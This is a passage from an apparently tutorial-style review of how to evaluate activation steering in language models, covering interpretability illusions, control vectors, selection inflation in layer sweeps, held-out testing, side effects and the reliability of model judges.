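To test this, Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that carries the order of the two names in the two-name task. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. They searched both the neurons of the layer-8 MLP block, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the original logit difference each patch removed on test sentences with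 new names and wording.

| What the patch replaced | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, the effect mostly disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding a direction that works is poor evidence that the block has learned anything about the task.

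They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that between layers 20 and 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction in the MLP neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite scores all fell below 0.001. A ROME edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a block that doesn't store the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't predict where editing works.

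### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of their toy network makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. The MLP block might also contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, in which case patching one would reveal a real part of the mechanism. They consider this unlikely because such exact cancellation would have to occur in very many blocks, and because directions of this kind exist even in a block with random weights.

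In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and several other researchers behind *pyvene* argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion, so the test may rule out explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the examples found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

The reply gives a good reason not to reject a direction merely because it has a disconnected part, since a feature spread over many neurons may well have one. The stronger evidence against the MLP direction is that patching the whole block didn't move the answer towards the wrong name. If the block normally carried the order of the names to the output, replacing all of its activations should have moved the answer that way at least somewhat, unless something cancelled the effect or a backup took over.

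A dormant pathway may be fine for steering, where the aim is to change behaviour, but it is misleading as evidence about how the model normally produces the answer. To study the normal mechanism, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

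### Control interventions

A change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the steering vector's particular direction mattered. Researchers can check this by repeating the experiment with a control vector, which shares some of the original's properties but lacks the one being tested.

The simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and positions. If it changes the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the effect comes from the length of the added vector. But outperforming a random vector is a weak test, because a random vector may have little overlap with the directions that the model uses. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$.

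Patrawala and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can matter a lot. Compared with random vectors of this kind, a cosine similarity of −0.1 between successive layers would be about six standard deviations from zero. When they drew pairs at random from the layers' real outputs, even a typical correction was only about three standard deviations from the mean of those pairs. The equivalent for steering is to build control vectors from differences between randomly chosen activations, because these differences vary along the same directions as the model's own states.

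Shuffled labels give a control that is closer still to the original. The analyst keeps the same examples and the same procedure, but assigns at random which activation in each pair counts as showing the behaviour. With $\delta_i$ for the difference in pair $i$ and $s_i$ for a random sign,

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\delta_i$$

The shuffled differences largely cancel, so with 100 pairs their average may be only a tenth as long as a typical difference, and the analyst has to scale it up to the length of the real vector. It is best to flip exactly half of the pairs, because otherwise some of the real vector survives in the average and the scaling magnifies it. If the real vector has a larger effect than each of 19 shuffled vectors, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

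A vector can beat both controls simply because the model is more sensitive to it. To rule this out, the analyst matches the control by its effect on unrelated text instead of by length. For small changes KL grows with the square of the strength, so if the steering vector has a target KL of $K_v$ and the control has a KL of $K_c$ at strength $\alpha$, a good first guess for the new strength is

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{K_v}{K_c}}$$

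If $K_v$ is 0.09 and $K_c$ is 0.01, the control needs three times its current strength. The analyst should then measure KL again, because the rule is only approximate.

This control can change how large an effect looks. In Sadeghi and Becker's abstention experiment, a random direction matched in this way had almost a third of the steering direction's effect in Qwen, so a similar share of the effect could have come from general disturbance. In Gemma, the random direction had only about 6% of the steering direction's effect.

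| Control | What it rules out if the steering vector does better | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size would change the behaviour | The model may be sensitive to many directions that random vectors miss |
| Shuffled labels | The examples or the procedure would give a working vector whatever the labels | The steering vector may disturb the model more |
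| Direction matched for KL on unrelated text | The steering vector works only by disturbing the model more | The two directions may disturb the task itself to different degrees |

None of these controls detects a flaw in the labels. If every happy story in the data is shorter than its sad partner, the steering vector may push the model towards short stories, and it would still outperform all three controls. Only new examples that separate the two properties, such as long happy stories and short sad ones, can show which of them the vector represents.

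## The risk of tuning an analysis to its measure

A layer can pass all of these controls and still look better than it is, because the analyst chose it for its high score. If 32 layers are equally useless, one will still score highest, and reporting only that score makes noise look like an effect. Scoring the chosen layer again on new data will expose this error, but it won't help if the measure can rise while the behaviour stays the same, as when a model picks the answer "Yes, I consent" more often but writes the same replies as before.

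### How much the best layer gains by chance

Suppose steering has no effect at any of 32 layers, and each layer's measured effect has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each measurement is right on average, but the highest one is not. The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.07, so the expected effect at the best layer is

$$2.07 \times 0.02 \approx 0.04$$

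An analyst who tested only one layer and measured an effect of 0.04, with a standard error of 0.02, would call it statistically significant. But in a sweep over 32 layers where the intervention has no true effect, there is a 56% chance that at least one estimate will be more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, assuming the estimates are independent.

The expected score of the winner rises slowly as the analyst tries more settings.

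| Independent settings compared | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best if the error is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 32 (every layer once) | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| 256 (every layer at eight strengths) | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| 4,960 (every set of three layers) | 3.7 | 0.07 |

*TopoSteer* rejects a search over all sets of layers as impractical. The last row gives another reason to avoid one.

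These figures are upper limits, because real layers don't have independent errors. An analyst normally tests every layer on the same questions, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, each error consists of a part common to all layers and a part specific to one. The common part moves the whole curve up or down without changing which layer wins, and it averages out over repeated experiments. The expected best becomes

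$$2.07 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

which is 0.029 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.013 for 0.9. More realistically, nearby layers are strongly correlated and distant ones are not. If the errors were identical within blocks of four layers, the sweep would contain only eight independent values, and the best would average 0.028.

Correlation between neighbouring layers reduces the inflation, but it makes a false result look more convincing because several of those layers can rise together by chance. A broad peak like the one Bajwa and Poesio found could reflect a real effect or a correlated error, and we can't tell which from its shape alone.

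The analyst can measure the inflation in a particular sweep without knowing the correlations. The analyst first records how much steering changed the behaviour on each question at every layer. Next, the analyst tosses a coin for each question and, if it lands heads, reverses the sign of that question's changes at every layer. The analyst then averages over questions at each layer, records the highest average, and repeats the coin tosses and averaging 1,000 times. If there is no real effect and rises and falls are equally likely, the 1,000 recorded values show how high the best layer's average tends to be by chance. If the best layer's actual average exceeds 95% of these values, it is unlikely to be due only to searching across layers.

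Inflation matters more when several layers have similar effects than when one is far better than the rest, because chance is more likely to decide which layer scores highest. If five layers each had a true effect of 0.10 and an independent error of 0.02, the highest-scoring one would average 0.123 in the sweep and 0.10 on new data.

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain scans, where they test thousands of locations at once. One study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, argues that interpretability researchers should treat their findings as statistical claims about causes. It also warns that correcting for the number of tests won't be enough, because several structures in a network may each be sufficient to explain the same behaviour.

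How researchers display their results also affects what readers conclude. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on brain imaging, points out that the salmon study's only figure showed the uncorrected results. Many readers misunderstood the study, even though its text repeated the right message throughout. *Go Figure* recommends showing estimates everywhere in the brain and fading the weak ones instead of hiding them. For a layer sweep, that means plotting the effect at every layer with its uncertainty.

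### Choices that don't appear in the sweep

Analysts also use pilot runs to pick a model, a layer or a version of a method that seems to work. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* is unusually open about such choices. It counts how often a steered model announces that its answer is wrong, starts again and does better. The researchers ran all their Gemma-2-27B experiments at both layer 22 and layer 34, and kept layer 22 because the model recovered more often there. They also chose layer 33 in Llama-3.3-70B after seeing favourable results.

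Llama's 3.8% recovery rate was measured at a favourable layer, so it may overstate how often the model recovers in general. Gemma's rate stayed below 1% even at the better of its two layers, so choosing that layer did not help the paper's claim that Llama recovers more often than the other models.

The researchers later tested Llama on 20 new prompts from other subjects and found a recovery rate of 5.0%, so the original rate is unlikely to be a fluke of the first 38 prompts. New data like this corrects for luck in the choice of a layer, but it doesn't show how often Llama recovers at the layers they didn't choose. Results from those layers are needed to tell whether the chosen one is typical.

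A choice can also favour one method over another. Bajwa and Poesio chose their steering layers with mean-difference vectors and then compared those vectors with other kinds at the same layers. They acknowledge that this mildly favours mean-difference vectors. *TopoSteer* has a similar problem because it counts wins for the better of its two versions.

### Freezing the choices before the final test

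In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj strictly separates choosing from testing. The study covers seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

1. Split each behaviour's questions into three sets. Sycophancy had 900 questions for building the vector, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. Corrigibility, the smallest, had 204, 68 and 68.
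2. Build a vector at every layer, and use the validation questions to choose a layer.
3. At that layer, measure how eight nonzero strengths affect accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).
4. Discard any strength that may lower accuracy by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Keep the strength with the largest behavioural gain among the rest, or leave the model unsteered if no strength is both safe and useful.
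5. Freeze the vector, layer and strength, and test them on unused questions for the behaviour and for all three benchmarks. A failure does not lead to a new choice.
6. Run the controls, further capability tests and written answers with the same frozen settings.

The limit in step 4 applies to the lower end of a confidence interval. If $L_k(\alpha)$ is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ at strength $\alpha$, the strength is acceptable when

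$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit. A strength therefore has to pass on its worst benchmark, with an allowance for sampling error.

The chosen layers were 11 to 16 in the three 32-layer models and 17 to 19 in Qwen, which has 28 layers. In Llama 2, layer 13 worked best for five of the seven behaviours, the same layer Panickssery and colleagues had found.

Combining four models, seven behaviours, two directions and three limits gave 168 results. Excluding those that left the model unsteered or repeated a setting, there were 109 different steering settings. Their average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the final test, and the settings ranked almost identically on both (rank correlation 0.945).

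Choosing the best setting thus inflated the measured gain very little on average, even though the search tried more than 100 combinations of layer and strength for each behaviour. The gains were large compared with the error, since a setting's gain typically differed by only 0.019 between the two sets. Neighbouring layers and strengths also give similar results, so the search made far fewer independent attempts than the number of combinations. An analyst studying an effect of 0.03 could not rely on the inflation being negligible.

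### Why the capability limit held less well

With a limit of 1 percentage point, Raj's procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24, 23 kept their behavioural gain on new questions, but only 9 of those also stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. With a limit of 3 points, the procedure steered the model in 55 cases, of which 48 kept their gain, 44 stayed within the limit and 40 did both. With a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did both.

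Part of the problem is how the procedure chooses a strength. It takes the acceptable strength with the largest gain, which is often the highest and so the closest to the limit. Some of the chosen strengths will have passed only because the benchmark questions happened to be favourable. These can fail on new questions, especially since a setting has to pass three benchmarks at once.

Sampling error also makes a 1-point limit hard to meet. Suppose steering does no damage on average but changes whether the model is right on 10% of 1,500 questions, equally often in each direction. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then

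$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1500}} \approx 0.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

and the lower end of a 95% interval around zero is about −1.6 points. This harmless setting would usually fail a 1-point limit and pass a 3-point one. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may reflect cautious confidence bounds rather than real damage. An analyst who wants a strict limit therefore needs more benchmark questions. With 6,000, the bound in this example would be −0.8.

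### Controls and effects outside the tests

In each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 control vectors of each of three kinds: random directions of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random directions matched for KL on unrelated prompts. The average effect was close to zero for all three kinds and 0.124 for the real vectors. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length random controls in 105 settings and of the KL-matched controls in 92.

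For shuffled labels, it did so in only 79 settings, and in 17 of 32 for Llama 3.1. The shuffling method may explain the lower number. Raj reversed each pair by an independent coin toss instead of reversing exactly half of them, so some controls probably kept part of the real vector and steered in the intended direction. The result is therefore weak evidence against the real vectors.

Other abilities declined even when results on the three benchmarks stayed within the limits. At the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more at higher relative strengths. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell by an average of 10 points. Each GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the interval excluded zero in 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

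Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, found that the choice of side-effect tests can determine whether steering looks safe. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards answering harmful requests, or away from hallucination or bias, and measured what else changed. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements, changed the most. Reducing one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Raj's three protected benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they could easily have missed changes like these.

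### From multiple choice to written answers

Raj's study measures behavioural gain as a change in the probability of one of two answers. To test whether the gain carried over to writing, Raj used the settings from the 3-point limit on 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. It was not shown which model had written the reply or how Raj had steered that model.

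| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or reduce sycophancy as intended, but it could only reduce refusal, and steering in either direction slightly raised the hallucination score. The same layer and strength gave a good result on one measure but not on the others. Raj did not check the judge against human raters, so the small differences for refusal and hallucination are uncertain.

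Raj reran every reply that reached the length cap with a higher cap of 4,096 tokens, but 12 of 288 sets of three replies still contained one that didn't stop. All 12 came from Llama 3.1. Seven of its 24 replies didn't stop when Raj steered it away from refusal, and five of 24 didn't stop when Raj steered it towards hallucination. A test that measures only the probabilities of two answers cannot detect this failure. Raj removed the affected sets before judging, so the scores in the table also leave out the most obvious failures.

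Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) reported a similar mismatch in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility with Panickssery and colleagues' layer-13 vector and asked the model whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When the question listed two options, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change," but when the options were removed, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

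Pres and colleagues then tested 50 open-ended prompts, each with one prewritten reply that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. They rescaled the log-likelihoods for each model and measured how steering changed the value for each reply. The table shows the average for the quarter of each group with the most room for improvement.

| Steering | Replies with the behaviour | Replies without it |
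|---|---|---|
| Towards truthfulness, by adjusting selected attention heads | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Towards corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Towards short-sighted choices | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The last two vectors made both desired and undesired replies less likely. Subtracting the likelihood of the undesired replies from that of the desired ones would show a gain of 0.03 in each case, even though the desired replies became less likely. Pres and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the success of such methods, and that their success depends on the behaviour. A weakness of their test is that GPT-4 wrote the replies, and Llama might never phrase an answer that way.

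A multiple-choice test may still be good enough for ranking methods, even if it can't show how well the best one will work in practice. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Mean-difference vectors ranked first on most datasets and second on the others, much as they had on the multiple-choice questions.

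A layer chosen without a full sweep can also do well on written answers. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked the layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models by $d'$, the separation between the two classes, and had a judge score open-ended answers. For vectors built from averages over the response tokens, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the improvement at the best layer in a full sweep, with 5 steered runs instead of 110. The best of the top three layers achieved 100%. These results support $d'$ more strongly than the earlier multiple-choice results on one model. But for vectors built from the last token alone, the top three layers in Qwen were far from the best for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy.

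Using fewer runs also reduces selection inflation. By chance, the best of 110 independent scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, while the best of 5 lies only 1.2 above it. A ranking from stored activations therefore helps here too, provided the analyst didn't tune the ranking rule on the same steering results.

Even results from open-ended tests may not carry over to other kinds of writing. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built and tuned vectors for writing traits in one setting, then used them for summaries and emails. Steering towards second-person narration or text organised under headers worked poorly in the new tasks, while steering towards the style of a tweet had a much stronger effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that most evaluations still use multiple choice and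 that researchers know much less about steering in free text. For now, a layer chosen by a multiple-choice sweep still needs testing on the intended task.

### Tuning by scores and then reading

Scoring the generated text doesn't remove the problem, because an analyst can still tune to a poor text score. Suppose the aim is to make a model mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, and the analyst counts the answers that contain "Eiffel". The count would include a reply that repeats the word until it reaches the length cap, but leave out a fluent reply about climbing the great iron tower in Paris.

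Adding scores helps, but the analyst then has to decide how to combine them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a model judge to rate, on three-level scales, whether a text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The hypothetical averages below use ratings of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
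| No steering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate steering | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Strong steering | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Strong steering has the highest concept score, no steering has the highest ordinary mean, and moderate steering has the highest harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any score it averages is zero. An analyst who picks the measure after seeing the scores can therefore justify any of the three settings.

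Very different sets of answers can also have the same average. An average concept score of 1 could mean that every answer mentions the tower awkwardly, or that half describe it well and half ignore it. Reading ten answers would usually show which is the case. If half ignore the tower, a higher strength might fix those answers but ruin the ones that already work.

### How far to trust a model judge

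Model judges can score thousands of replies, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* relies on a check in which five people each rated 30 steered texts from Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.57 between human raters and 0.58 between the judge and the raters. This supports using the judge in place of one human rater, but it also shows that individual ratings from both people and the judge are noisy.

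Other checks are small or have weak designs. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared a judge with one human annotator on 50 texts and found agreement of about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on 100 texts from diffusion language models. The judge matched the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and only 73% for fluency. The annotators saw each of the judge's labels and marked whether they agreed, which probably raised all four numbers. The low figure for fluency matters most for choosing a steering strength, because broken text usually limits how strongly an analyst can steer.

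Judges can rank texts the same way and still disagree about the size of an effect. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 72 steering conditions. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84, but their averages were 0.22 and 0.40. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23. It rose to 0.85 once the researchers put both judges' scores on the same scale. Either judge would therefore serve for ranking layers, but a claim that steering reached a score of 0.3 would depend on the judge used.

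The same issue affects yes-or-no labels. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a model judge labelled 46.3% of 28,400 replies to harmless requests as refusals, while a search for explicit refusal phrases flagged 34.4%. This 12-point gap is as large as many reported steering effects. It would cancel in a comparison between two layers only if steering didn't change how the model phrases its refusals.

Judges' agreement on single comparisons can be quite low. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asked judges from two model families whether a steered reply, an unsteered reply or neither showed more of a value. They agreed on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons, or 73.0% excluding ties. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as changing the judge did. The main conclusion about which method worked better still held under both judges for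 three of the four kinds of vector, so averages over many replies are more reliable than any one verdict.

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, since they may share the same errors. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes both a sound judge and a poor one. Its main judge looked for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right", and five models agreed 90% to 96% of the time about whether a reply contained one. The researchers also tried a broader judge that rated any gradual return to the topic from 0 to 10. A person who hadn't seen this judge's scores rated 40 of the same replies, and gave an average of only 3.3 to those the judge had rated 8 or higher.

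When the researchers read the replies, they found that the judge had rewarded text that was never off topic, text in other languages, and text that stayed mildly off topic throughout. They excluded this judge from all their quantitative claims. Without the blind check, they might have greatly overstated how often models recover from steering.

### What reading adds and how it misleads

Reading the output is the quickest way to find failures that nobody thought to measure, such as endless repetition, incoherent sentences and replies that use the right words with the wrong meaning. The corrigibility reply that Pres and colleagues quote is an example of the last kind. It is polite and fluent and mentions authorisation, but the model declines the change it was supposed to accept.

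Analysts who rely on reading may also be tempted to pick examples that fit their claim. Jafari and colleagues say they cherry-picked theirs. Raj says the quoted replies were chosen afterwards for their strong contrast, and does not use them as quantitative evidence. Such examples can show what an effect looks like, but not how often it occurs.

A single reply can mislead, even if it is chosen at random. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 towards short-sighted choices and offered it a car now or a better one in a year. It chose "the latter", which looks as if the steering failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a 39% probability of being the next token, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. The steering had done more than the single reply suggested.

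A random sample of moderate size avoids most of these problems. If a failure affects 5% of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random replies is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which is 40% for 10 replies and 92% for 50. The analyst should sample from each model, behaviour and direction separately. Raj's endless replies made up 29% of one condition and 21% of another but none of the rest, so a small sample from the whole study could have missed them.

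Blinding matters as well, because a reader who expects a steered reply to be sycophantic may find sycophancy in it. To prevent this, someone else can mix steered, unsteered and control replies and remove the labels. The blinding won't be perfect, because strong steering sometimes produces odd wording that shows which replies were steered.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a layer

The order of the steps matters, because each one should use only information that the analyst is allowed to have at that stage.

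1. Fix the measure before the sweep. Write down the behaviour, the prompts, the range of relative strengths, the limit on side effects and the rule for combining scores. If the claim is about what the model writes, the main measure should score written text.
2. Divide the data into separate sets for building the vector, choosing the settings and the final test. The final set has to be large enough for the effect in question. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, a standard error of 0.01 takes $(0.3/0.01)^2 = 900$ questions.
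3. Sweep the layers and show every one with its uncertainty. Report how many layers, strengths, vectors and measures the analyst tried, including those in pilot runs.
4. Choose a setting from the range that performs about equally well, preferably not one that only just meets the limit on side effects. A setting with some margin is more likely to pass again.
5. Read a blinded random sample of replies from the validation prompts, and compare the judge's scores with the reader's. If the measure turns out to reward the wrong thing, change it now and repeat the sweep.
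6. Freeze everything and run the final test once, with control vectors and at least a few side-effect tests that played no part in the selection. Report the result even if it is disappointing, and count replies that never end as failures. If the analyst changes the layer, strength or measure after seeing this result, the new version needs a new test set.
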